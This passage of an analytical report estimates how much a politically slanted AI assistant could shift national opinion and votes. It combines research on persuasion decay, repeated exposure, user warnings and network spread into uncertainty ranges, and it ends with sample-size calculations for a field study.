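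| Source of the surviving share | Share left | Weekly carry-over rate | Long-run multiplier | Multiplier after ten weekly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 33% after 30 days | 0.77 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) | 36% to 42% after a month | 0.79 to 0.82 | 4.7 to 5.5 | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition question only | 38% after five weeks | 0.82 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
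| Lin and colleagues | 33% after 41 days | 0.83 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, average of three questions | 57% after five weeks | 0.89 | 9.3 | 6.3 |

The long-run multiplier is very sensitive to r when r is high. The 95% interval around the five-week effect of 0.206 runs from about 0.14 to 0.27. Even if we treat the immediate effect as exact, the multiplier could be between about 6 and 17. But when Lin and colleagues compared their randomly assigned groups directly, they couldn't rule out that the whole effect had disappeared, in which case the multiplier would be close to 1.

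These differences matter less over a campaign because it is short. After ten weekly answers, the multipliers in the table range only from 4.1 to 6.3. The middle exposure assumption is only five answers in ten weeks. If those answers are evenly spaced, the shift on the day of the last one is 2.3 times the effect of a single answer at the lower carry-over rate and 3.3 times at the higher rate.

The accumulated shift also depends on continued use. If the developer removed the slant, half of the shift would fade in just under three weeks in the first case and about six weeks in the second.

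### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every answer affects the same opinion. But a user who asks about ten different issues gets one dose on each, and those doses add up only to the extent that they affect a shared judgement, such as her view of a party. The model also assumes a fixed number of answers, whereas in Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation of cable news, viewers whose politics moved towards a channel's then watched more of it.

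These estimates also assume that the same fraction of the shift fades every week. Suppose instead that two thirds of each answer's effect disappears within a week and the remaining third is permanent. A follow-up survey after a month would still find a third of the effect left, as in the first case above. After ten weekly answers, the last would count in full and the other nine for a third each, giving a multiplier of 4.0, close to the 4.1 from steady fading. After a year, however, the multiplier would be 18 instead of 4.4. A single follow-up survey can't show which pattern holds, so it is much more useful for estimating the effect over one campaign than over years of use.

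### How quickly television advertisements wear off

Research on advertising gives a better picture of how effects fade, because campaigns run advertisements for weeks while pollsters interview voters every day. In January 2006, researchers randomly assigned when Governor Rick Perry's television advertisements would start in 18 Texas media markets, and how often they would run. They tracked opinion by interviewing about 1,000 registered voters a day (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network for randomised policy trials, the advertisements improved Perry's standing by 4.73 points in the weeks they aired. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points. Because almost none of the effect carried over from one week to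 the next, the multiplier is about 1, so the tenth week of advertising would leave Perry no further ahead than the first.

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) found slightly more persistence in the 2000 presidential election. The study matched about 12,000 survey interviews to the advertisements that had run in each respondent's area over the previous six weeks. Half of an advertisement's effect was gone in about four days, but some of it lasted at least six weeks. If the effect kept halving every four days, the weekly carry-over rate would be about 0.30 and the multiplier 1.4. The true build-up is larger because part of the effect fades more slowly than that.

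They also simulated a six-week campaign in which households saw two advertisements a day for one candidate and one for the other. In a presidential race, the candidate with more advertisements gained about 0.5 points from one day of this advantage and 2.9 points from all six weeks, about six times as much. In races for governor and Congress, one day added about 2.5 points and all six weeks only 2.6, because half the effect faded within one or two days.

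The ranking experiments showed that people are easiest to persuade about unfamiliar candidates, but these results suggest that the effects may also fade fastest in those candidates' races. An assistant's slant might therefore build up less in voters' views of a county judge than of a president, even if each answer about the judge has more effect. The evidence on lasting effects in smaller races is weak, though, because few of them had much early advertising to study.

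The estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the decline. For the presidential race, the half-life is 11 days if the effect loses the same fraction each day, but two days if it falls steeply and then flattens. The steep curves fit the data slightly better. Hill and colleagues explain this shape by two ways of forming an opinion. Most people, when asked, put together an answer from whatever they remember, so a message affects them only while they remember it. Others update a running judgement as each message arrives and keep the judgement after forgetting the message. A mixture of the two produces a large effect that fades quickly and a small one that lasts, so a multiplier based on steady fading is unreliable over several years.

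Effects that fade quickly can still change votes if they arrive late. In county election returns from 2000, advertisements aired the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those aired over the previous six weeks. A voter who asks an assistant about the candidates with the ballot in front of her will vote before she forgets the answer, so for people like her the effect of one answer matters more than any multiplier.

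### Whether an answer lasts longer than an advertisement

The effects of written arguments seem to last longer than those of advertisements. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five opinion articles in two randomised experiments. The articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. The AI conversations fall between the advertisements and the articles, with a third to a little over half of their effect left after about a month.

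Effort is one possible reason. Laboratory studies reviewed by Hill and colleagues found that opinion changes tended to last longer when people had to write out their reactions to a message, and a person chatting with an assistant writes as well as reads. But participants in the article and chatbot experiments were paying attention because researchers had asked them to. Someone who glances at an AI summary above her search results pays less attention, more like a television viewer during a commercial break. A weekly carry-over rate of 0.8 or 0.9 is plausible for long conversations about politics, but a rate nearer 0.3 may be right for summaries and passing remarks.

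### Repeated exposure in one sitting

Effects also fail to add up for reasons other than fading. Epstein and two colleagues tested repetition in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, with 1,488 undecided American voters in three experiments. Each experiment simulated a different platform and gave participants three rounds of content favouring the same candidate. In the first, people searched for information about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump three times, for up to 15 minutes each time. In the second, people saw 14 posts per round on a copy of Twitter, including two alerts with bad news about one of two Australian candidates. In the third, people chose two questions per round about the same Australian candidates and heard a simulated voice assistant answer them.

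The table shows vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate. The baseline is always the number who chose that candidate before the first round.

| Simulated platform | After one round | After two | After three | Third divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 1.6 |
| Twitter | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 1.4 |
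| Alexa voice assistant | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 1.4 |

Three rounds had about one and a half times the effect of one. Epstein and his colleagues call these effects additive, and each round did add something, but if the effects had added up fully, three rounds would have had three times the effect of one. The third round always added less than the second. Participants had little time to forget anything between rounds, so most of the shortfall must have a cause other than forgetting.

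In the Alexa experiment, the cause is partly that few people were left to persuade. Participants began almost evenly divided, so a VMP of 98.6% means nearly everyone ended up choosing the favoured candidate. This can't explain the results for search, where most people who preferred the other candidate never switched. More material of the same kind probably wouldn't have persuaded some of them. Participants also spent less time on each search, down from 7.3 minutes in the first round to 5.1 in the third, and a third of the pages available in the second round had already appeared in the first.

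A second term in the carry-over model can represent this saturation:

S_t = r × S_(t−1) + b × (1 − S_(t−1)/K)

K is the largest shift the slant could produce in a person. Each new answer adds less as the shift approaches K, and the long-run level becomes b / (1 − r + b/K). Suppose that K is 5 points and the first answer again shifts a person by half a point. The limit then reduces the long-run shift from 2.2 points to 1.5 at the lower carry-over rate, and from 4.7 to 2.4 at the higher rate. If the first answer shifted a person by only a twentieth of a point, the limit would hardly matter, because the total shift would stay far below it. The experiments used strongly biased material, so they probably exaggerate how soon the effect of a slight lean would level off.

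Differences between people who start on opposite sides of an issue also fit the idea of a limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on British policy questions. The models beat the humans by 8.7 points among people whose initial support for the policy was fairly low, and by 3.7 points among those whose initial support was fairly high. The researchers suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move.

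Slant from several sources may add up too. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* reports that similarly biased content on three platforms in succession had a larger combined effect than such content on one. A voter might get the same lean from a chatbot and from the AI summaries in her search results. An estimate that counts only the chatbot would then miss part of her exposure.

None of the repeated-exposure experiments followed people afterwards, so they didn't measure a carry-over rate. They show how effects combine within an hour, while the chatbot follow-ups show how a single effect fades over a month. Estimating the effect of weekly use requires combining these findings, without evidence that they combine the way they do in the model. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with AI responses written in advance, lists the gradual effect of repeated, consistent answers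 as an open question.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to real weekly use. In it, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI model. Each person kept the same model and the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After every conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views. These ratings could show whether people find the fourth conversation as influential as the first. They can't be used to estimate the net shift in opinion, because they record the amount of change but not its direction, and the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a model. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those who kept coming back may have been more receptive than those who dropped out.

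### Users who learn to discount the source

Repeated use also gives people more chances to notice a slant. In Epstein's earlier voice-assistant experiment, 5% of participants suspected bias after one slanted answer and 41% after six. If people who suspect bias discount the answers, b falls over time.

DiGiuseppe and Robison, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much warning people of political bias reduces ChatGPT's ability to persuade them. Their 2,144 American participants discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, some after a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23%. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell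 from 34% without a warning to 22% with the stronger one.

The warned participants kept paying attention, and they wrote more and argued back more. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, so a reputation for bias could reduce both the effect of each answer and the number of answers people seek.

If the 28% discount applied to every answer from the start, the 4.4 multiplier would fall to about 3.2, so most of the effect would remain. A default slant to the left would mainly lose influence over Republicans, who were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against them even without a warning. If only Republicans discounted the answers, and they made up half of the users, the average effect would fall by about 14%. It would fall further if a left-leaning assistant would otherwise move Republicans most.

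In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told participants that developers or others can instruct a model to persuade, and that it may select information to favour one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the model's effect on attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the model would argue did no better than the general warning, so knowing that a model may be instructed to persuade may matter more than knowing its politics. Trust in AI overall did not fall significantly, so people might remember the warning and keep using assistants as much as before.

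Both studies tested a warning given just before a single conversation with a model that researchers had told to persuade. They are better evidence about how a public controversy over bias would affect users than about what users work out for themselves from occasional political answers. In the experiments with slanted writing suggestions, even an explicit warning made no difference.

### When AI edits what people tell each other

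An assistant can also influence people who never use it, because its users write to and talk with others. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied what happens when people let an AI polish their social media posts before others read them. They had nine language models rewrite human posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

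A questionnaire about a model's politics is a poor guide to how it edits people's posts. The correlation between the models' stated opinions and the direction of their edits was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed favourable views but edited posts to be less favourable.

To see how such edits could affect a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In each round, she forms a new opinion by taking a weighted average of her starting opinion and the opinions in other people's posts. Her stubbornness, L, is the weight she gives to her starting opinion, and those posts get the remaining 1 − L.

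Before anyone reads a post, the AI changes the opinion x in it to

m × x + (1 − m) × n

Here m is the AI's fidelity to the original opinion, and n is the position the AI treats as neutral, so its edits leave posts at n unchanged. If m is 1, the AI changes nothing. If m is 0.9, it moves every post a tenth of the way towards n.

Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.40, n is 0.70 and m is 0.9. Editing everyone's posts once moves the average opinion in them by a tenth of the gap, from 0.40 to 0.43. Readers then move part of the way towards what they have read, and write new posts from their changed opinions. The AI edits those posts too, so the shift grows until people's stubbornness balances it. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person's total influence on others equals the influence others have on her, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off shift of 0.03 multiplied by

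(1 − L) / (L + (1 − L)(1 − m))

With m = 0.9 and L = 0.3, this amplification factor is about 1.9, and the average ends up near 0.46. With L = 0.6, the factor is about 0.6, and the average reaches only 0.42. At this level of fidelity, the network therefore amplifies the AI's bias if people's stubbornness is below about 0.47 and dampens it if they are more stubborn than that.

The formula closely resembles the carry-over model. The share of the existing shift that people pass on in each round, m(1 − L), corresponds to r, and the AI's new edits correspond to b. With m = 0.9 and L = 0.3, the share is 0.63.

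The factor can also mislead if read alone, because it is largest when the edits are smallest. If m falls from 0.9 to 0.5, each edit moves opinions five times as far. The factor for L = 0.3 drops from 1.9 to about 1.1, but the final shift is still about three times as large.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on those of Google's Gemma. When 60% of the simulated users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. The shift was strongest where opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Users who adopted the AI let it edit everything they wrote on the topic for 100 rounds, which is far more than most people would do.

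These results come from a model, and nobody has measured such amplification in a real population. Other researchers have checked the standard version of the model against experiments with people, but without an AI altering the messages. The predicted amplification depends mostly on stubbornness, which is likely to differ between topics and people. Readers might also give less weight to posts that sound machine-written.

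Different AI systems may also shift opinion in different directions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which Grok explains other people's posts, the explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones, whereas Gemma's edits favoured the pro-choice side. They traced Grok's lean to a single line in X's instructions, an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. A company could therefore introduce or remove such a bias quickly. Biases on different platforms could also partly cancel out.

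### Spread through ordinary conversation

Most slanted answers instead reach other people through ordinary conversation. The user reads an answer, changes her mind slightly and talks to friends in her own words, with no AI in between. The same equations give a much smaller effect for this case. If m is 1, and people are equally stubborn and influence one another equally, discussion does not change the average opinion. For example, if answers move the starting opinions of 15% of people by two points, the average shift is 0.3 points both before and after people talk. Discussion moves the users part of the way back and their friends forward by the same total amount.

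The total shift would be larger if assistant users influenced others more than others influenced them, and smaller if they influenced others less. In either case, adding their friends' shift to the users' full original shift would count part of the effect twice.

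## Calculating a national estimate and its range

The pieces of evidence combine into a single product:

net shift = share exposed × effect of one exchange × lab-to-field factor × carry-over multiplier × network factor

The effect of one exchange is the average shift, in percentage points, among people who read a slanted answer, after subtracting any shift in the opposite direction. The other four terms have no unit, so the result is also in percentage points, but of the whole population instead of the readers. An effect on support for a policy gives a national change in support for that policy. Estimating a change in vote share requires an effect on vote choice.

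The table assumes that one exchange moves its readers by one point in a survey experiment.

| Term | Unit | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | Share of adults | 8% | 40% | Measured in surveys |
| Effect of one exchange | Percentage points among readers | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
| Lab-to-field factor | None | 0.14 | 0.60 | Experts' guesses about video advertisements |
| Carry-over multiplier | None | 4.4 | 9.3 | Borrowed from experiments on deliberate persuasion |
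| Network factor | None | 1 | 1.9 | Taken from a mathematical model |
| Net shift | Percentage points of the population | 0.05 | 4.2 | Product of the five terms |

In an election with 150 million voters, 0.05 points is about 75,000 votes and 4.2 points is more than six million.

Researchers have measured only one of the terms, the share exposed, for assistants in everyday use. For the lab-to-field factor, Chen and colleagues surveyed 12 experts about YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. An assistant's answer might keep more of its effect than these advertisements do, because the user asked for it, or less, because the user can stop reading at any point.

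The high case overstates the effect in two ways. First, its multiplier of 9.3 requires weekly answers on the same subject for many months, and a ten-week campaign with nine answers gives only about 6. Second, its network factor of 1.9 comes from a model in which an AI edits people's posts round after round, so multiplying it by the carry-over term counts some repetition twice. Ordinary conversation has a factor of about 1. With these two corrections, the high case falls to 0.40 × 0.60 × 6, or 1.4 points. If the network factor were 8.9, the largest amplification in Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulations, the original high case would rise to 20 points, an effect that is hard to believe for any news source.

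The true effect could also be smaller than the low case, which uses the experts' median rather than their lowest answer and assumes weekly use. If people ask only one question in the whole campaign and the lab-to-field factor is 1%, the estimate is less than a thousandth of a point.

### Why the range is the main result

The high figure is 86 times the low one. By choosing among defensible values, someone could get 0.05 points to show that slant is harmless, or 4.2 to show that it decides elections. A single number between them would mostly reflect its author's choices. The ordinary average, 2.1 points, is almost exactly half the high figure because the low one barely affects it.

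The two ends of the range also imply very different effects on election outcomes. Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, a study of how far media owners could influence elections, calculates that the vote gap between the main parties in American presidential elections over 50 years averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. If future gaps follow a bell curve with that spread, and leaving aside the Electoral College, a slant that always added 0.05 points to the same party's vote share would reverse about 0.3% of elections, while one that added 4.2 points would reverse about 26%.

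Exposure contributes most to the width of the range. Its high value is 5 times its low value, compared with 4.3 times for the lab-to-field factor, 2.1 for the carry-over multiplier and 1.9 for the network factor. Knowing exposure exactly would reduce the ratio between the highest and lowest national estimates from 86 to 17, while knowing the network factor exactly would reduce it only to 45.

This comparison leaves out the effect of one exchange, which the table fixes at one percentage point. The experiments on default slant found effects from 0.01 SD, in the comparison with internet search, to 0.14 SD, in the comparison with Wikipedia. If opinions follow a bell curve and people divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, those effects equal about 0.4 and 5.6 points. The larger effect is 14 times the smaller, a wider spread than for any other term in the table. The national estimate is proportional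 to this effect, so an effect of 0.4 points gives a national range of 0.02 to 1.7 points, and an effect of 5.6 points gives 0.3 to 24. A 24-point shift isn't credible, which shows that the highest values of all the terms can't be right at once.

### Replacing single values with distributions

Multiplying all the low values together assumes that every term is low at once, which is unlikely if the terms are unrelated. The analyst can avoid this problem by choosing a plausible distribution for each term, then having a computer draw a random value from each, multiply the draws, and repeat this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the range to report.

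A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, suits terms that can't be negative and whose errors are proportional. It also makes simulation unnecessary, because the spreads combine by a simple rule:

ln(R) = √(Σ ln(r)²)

Here r is the ratio of the high to the low value for one term, R is the same ratio for the result, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the low and high values in the table are the ends of the middle 90% for each term, and the effect stays at one point, R is about 11 instead of 86. The national range becomes 0.14 to 1.5 points, with a median of 0.46.

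That range is too narrow, because it still includes no uncertainty about the effect of one exchange and excludes expert answers below 14%. The next table uses wider ranges for a ten-week campaign, with a network factor of 1. The last column shows how much each term contributes to the sum under the square root.

| Term | Middle 90% | Share of the uncertainty (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-to-field factor | 1% to 60% | 57% |
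| Effect of one exchange | 0.4 to 5.6 points | 24% |
| Carry-over multiplier | 1 to 6 | 11% |
| Share exposed | 8% to 40% | 9% |

The estimate ranges from 0.003 to 0.8 points, with a median of 0.05. Centring the lab-to-field factor on the experts' median of 14%, instead of halfway between their extremes on a logarithmic scale, would raise the median estimate to about 0.09. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the lab-to-field factor, which is based on 12 experts' opinions about a different medium. Measuring the effect of assistants' answers in ordinary use would improve the estimate much more than better surveys of who asks assistants about politics.

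The terms may also be correlated. Someone who only glances at an answer is probably less affected by it and forgets it sooner, so a low lab-to-field factor would tend to come with a low multiplier, making the true range wider than if the terms were independent. Exposure and repetition would have the opposite effect on the range. The total number of political messages limits both, so a high value for one would tend to come with a low value for the other. A simulation can account for this by drawing the total first and then dividing it among users.

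A lognormal distribution also rules out an effect that is zero or in the unexpected direction, though the evidence allows for both. The interval for the comparison with internet search ran from about −0.03 to 0.04 SD. If an analyst drew the effect from a normal distribution matching that interval, roughly a third of the draws would fall below zero.

### Slant in opposite directions

The formula gives the wrong answer if it uses one average effect for users whom the assistant pushes in different directions. Calculating the shift for each group separately and adding the results, weighted by group size, corrects this error.

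Suppose a country divides evenly into a left-wing and a right-wing half, and 70% of the left and 30% of the right support a policy. In each half, 15% of people use an assistant that agrees with them, and its answers move support among those users two points towards their own side's position. Support rises to 70.3% on the left and falls to 29.7% on the right. National support is still 50%, so the net shift is zero, but the gap between the two halves has grown from 40 points to 40.6. An analyst interested in polarisation needs to report that gap separately.

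An assistant that reinforces users' existing views is likely to have a default slant as well. If the same assistant moved left-wing users two points left and right-wing users one point right, the net shift would be 0.075 points to the left and the gap between the two sides would grow by 0.45 points. Even with no net shift in opinion, votes could change if the assistant increased turnout more among one side's supporters than the other's.

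Rival assistants can offset each other in the same way. If 10% of voters use an assistant that moves them two points left, and another 5% use one that moves them two points right, the net shift is 0.1 points to the left instead of 0.2. Prat similarly argues that a media owner's influence shrinks when others push in the opposite direction. This offset is probably small for now, because none of the six assistants in the Washington Post's test leaned right on balance. If future assistants leaned in opposite directions and users chose the one they agreed with, the effect on the country would be much the same as that of a single assistant that flattered everyone.

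### What campaigns pay for attention

Chen and colleagues collected the experts' predictions for a different purpose, to compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaign methods. Their video of a teacher had raised support for the tuition policy by about five points after five weeks. They multiplied that effect by 1%, the lowest expert answer, to get a real-world effect of 0.05 points. Practitioners told them that a thousand views cost about $50 in the 2024 campaign, so each person persuaded would cost $100. A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them.

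For chatbots, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, which came to $3.68 each, or $74 per person persuaded. Offering a $1 reward brought this down to $53. Recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, cost $48. (Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.)

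Chatbots look cheaper only because the calculation treats the two methods differently. It assumes that 1% of the video's effect in the survey would carry over outside it, but 100% of the chatbot's, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. To match the video's cost of $100 per person, a chatbot would have to retain at least 48% of its effect if its users were recruited through Prolific, and 74% if they were recruited through unpaid Meta advertisements. If both methods retained 14% of their effect, the experts' median, the video would cost about $7 per person and the chatbots between $340 and $530. The calculation also counts anyone who came to support the tuition policy as a vote, although the experiment didn't measure voting.

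Reach was a bigger obstacle than cost. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade 5,500 people. When the Meta advertisement offered a reward, 8,253 people saw it and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. In a 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Greater persuasiveness would lower the cost per person persuaded but wouldn't make anyone more willing to start a conversation.

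An assistant that people already use has almost none of these costs. In the first Meta trial, running the model cost about five cents per conversation, and the other $3.63 went to getting people's attention. If 8% of American adults ask a chatbot about an election, that is about 21 million people, nearly 20 times as many as the Meta campaign could have engaged. A slant in the answers reaches all of them at no extra cost to the developer.

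A campaign can target persuadable voters in competitive states, while a default slant reaches whoever asks the assistant a question. A national average could therefore misstate the slant's effect on who wins. The influence of traditional media also varies by state. According to Columbia Business School, the New York Times has less political power in swing states than elsewhere, while Rupert Murdoch's outlets, including Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, have more.

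### Fake news in 2016

Some commentators credited Donald Trump's 2016 victory to false stories on social media. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) estimated how many votes such stories could have changed.

The researchers first measured exposure by asking 1,200 people whether they remembered specific false headlines. About 15% recalled seeing each one, but about 14% recalled headlines that the researchers had made up, so nearly all of the apparent exposure was false memory. They applied the small difference to the 156 false stories in their database and estimated that the average adult saw and remembered 1.14 of them. Surveys about AI assistants could contain the same error, and few include a question that would reveal it.

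Allcott and Gentzkow based the effect of each story on an estimate that one additional television advertisement changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a false story was about as persuasive as an advertisement, all the stories together changed vote shares by hundredths of a point, far less than Trump's margin in the decisive states. Facebook users shared the pro-Trump stories 30 million times and the pro-Clinton ones 7.6 million times. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net effect of 0.014 points, down from about 0.02.

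Their method needs no lab-to-field factor because the advertising estimate describes voters outside a laboratory. Its weak point is the comparison between a story and an advertisement. They point out that a report that the Pope had endorsed Trump would be more surprising than a typical advertisement, and might have a larger effect on a reader who believed it. But many readers of pro-Trump stories already planned to vote for him.

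The same calculation works for assistants. If 15% of voters receive five political answers each, the average is 0.75 answers per voter. If each answer shifts votes by 0.02 points, as a television advertisement does, the total shift is 0.015 points. The low exposure assumption, in which 8% of voters receive one answer each, gives 0.002 points. The high assumption, in which 40% receive nine each, gives 0.07 points. To produce the 4.2 points in the high case, each answer would need about 60 times the effect of a television advertisement.

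### An upper limit based on attention

Prat took the opposite approach and calculated the most that a media owner could achieve if voters never suspected bias. The calculation uses each source's attention share. A source's share is 1 for a voter who follows nothing else, one half for a voter who follows it and one other source, and so on. Its overall share is the average across all voters.

Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, give a simple derivation. Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the vote if all reporting were fair. An owner with attention share a then backs candidate A so effectively that a fraction a of all voters choose A. B keeps (1 − a) × s. The owner can force a tie when this equals one half, so s = 1 / (2(1 − a)). B's lead under fair reporting would have been 2s − 1, which gives

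largest lead the owner can overturn = a / (1 − a)

A channel with a third of all attention could therefore turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie. In surveys of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries, the most powerful organisation in the average country had about 12% of attention and could overturn a lead of up to 15 points. Murdoch's American outlets, which Prat treats as a single organisation, could overturn a lead of up to 22 points.

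These are limits rather than predictions, since most people don't believe everything they hear. To allow for scepticism, Prat multiplies a by the share of voters who take biased reports at face value, which he chose to match the effect of Fox News in 2000. Fox had 16.3% of attention and produced a gain of 0.7 points in vote share, or 1.4 points of lead, which implies that about 8.5% of voters take biased reports at face value. At that share, Murdoch's outlets together would have about a 9% chance of being able to change the winner of a presidential election by backing whichever candidate was slightly behind. The result depends heavily on the study used for the match. Martin and Yurukoglu's larger estimate of Fox's influence gives a lead of 8.7 points instead of 1.4.

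Suppose 15% of voters use assistants for political information and divide their attention equally between assistants and three other sources. The assistants' combined attention share is then 3.75%, and the limit is a lead of 3.9 points. If 8.5% of voters are naive, the limit falls to a lead of 0.3 points, or 0.16 points of vote share. The calculation assumes that all assistants lean the same way and that their answers are as one-sided as a partisan channel. Attention is also harder to assign to an assistant than to a newspaper, because when an assistant summarises an article, some of the influence belongs to the journalist who chose the facts.

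### Comparison with measured effects

The different methods can be set beside the measured effect of Fox News.

| Method | Change in vote share |
|---|---|
| Combined formula, low and high cases | 0.05 to 4.2 points |
| Combined formula with wide distributions, one campaign | 0.003 to 0.8 points |
| Each answer equal to one television advertisement | 0.002 to 0.07 points |
| Attention limit matched to Fox News, illustration | Up to 0.16 points |
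| Fox News in 2000, averaged over the country (measured) | 0.15 to 0.2 points |

The high case is more than 20 times the measured effect of Fox News. Fox was available to only about a third of households at the time, but its viewers chose a channel with an open political slant, and many watched for at least half an hour a week. A few mildly slanted answers during a campaign seem unlikely to have 20 times the effect. The main reason to take such large numbers seriously is the modelled effect of Fox in 2008, which was more than six points, but that effect depends on years of viewing at about an hour a week per household.

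The other comparisons suggest an effect of a few tenths of a point or less in a single campaign. They don't rule out a larger one, because each relies on an analogy. Users may be less guarded with an assistant than viewers are with Fox or a campaign advertisement, and they get an answer when they want to know something. Either difference could make an answer more persuasive than an advertisement, although its milder slant should make it less persuasive. The Associated Press's change of wording, a closer parallel, had no detectable effect on votes, but that estimate doesn't rule out an effect of a few tenths of a point.

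### Common errors

Four mistakes can make an estimate much too large.

| Mistake | Invented example | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Gross movement for net | Answers win over three readers in a hundred and repel one, and the analyst counts four instead of two | 2 times |
| Undecided voters for all voters | Answers affect only the 10% who are undecided, and the analyst applies the effect to everyone | 10 times |
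| Immediate effect for lasting effect | A third of the effect remains on election day, and the analyst uses the first measurement | 3 times |
| Margin for vote share | A party gains one point and its lead grows by two, and the analyst reports a two-point gain in share | 2 times |

An analyst who made all four would overstate the effect 120 times, more than the whole distance between the low and high cases.

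The claim that search rankings shift votes by 20% rests on the first mistake, because it leaves out the people who moved away from the favoured candidate. The formula for search engines avoids the second mistake by including the share of voters who are undecided, but headlines about the experiments usually omit that share.

Even specialists can blur the fourth. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat writes that the largest vote share a source can swing is its attention share times the share of naive voters. With 8% of attention and 25% naive voters, that is 2%. Kennedy and Prat use the same two numbers but get a 1-percentage-point swing in vote share, which changes the lead by 2 points. The results differ because the source controls 2% of voters, but in a close race about half would have backed its candidate anyway.

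## Designing a study that could establish the effect

For a single campaign, the estimates run from a few thousandths of a point to most of a point. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of an answer's effect survives outside a survey experiment. A field study could measure the effect directly. It would need slant that differs between people by chance, a record of the answers they received, and measurements of their opinions or votes after weeks of use. It would also need enough people to detect a very small difference, which is more than most research budgets can pay for.

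### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect. They combine this with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 is the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The required sample size is proportional to 1/d², so halving the effect quadruples the number of people the study needs.

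Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations (SD) takes about 39,000 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 SD takes about 157,000. When a party has roughly half the vote, a vote counted as 0 or 1 has an SD of 0.5, so detecting a change of half a percentage point in vote share (0.01 SD) also takes about 157,000 people per group.

A study needs fewer participants if researchers also survey them before it begins. Most variation in political opinion comes from differences that already existed, and researchers can subtract the part that the earlier answers predict. If those answers explain a share R² of the variation, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − R². A correlation of about 0.87 between earlier and later answers explains 75% of the variation, which cuts the required sample to a quarter. Answers to a single question rarely correlate that strongly, because people answer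 it somewhat differently each time, but an average of several questions can.

| Effect to detect | People per group | If earlier answers explain 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 SD (default GPT-4o summaries against Wikipedia) | 800 | 200 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.01 SD, or half a point of vote share | 157,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.05 points of vote share | 15.7 million | 3.9 million |

The last row is the median national estimate for one campaign. Detecting it requires such a large sample because the average includes everyone who never asked an assistant about politics. If 15% of voters are exposed, the same estimate implies a shift of a third of a point among them, and a study of exposed voters alone would need about 353,000 people per group.

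A study that is too small can also overestimate the effects it finds. If the four groups in the history experiment were equal, each had about 480 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.18 SD. In a study that size, a smaller effect usually reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate, so the reported 0.14 SD may well be too high.

### What advertisers learned about small effects

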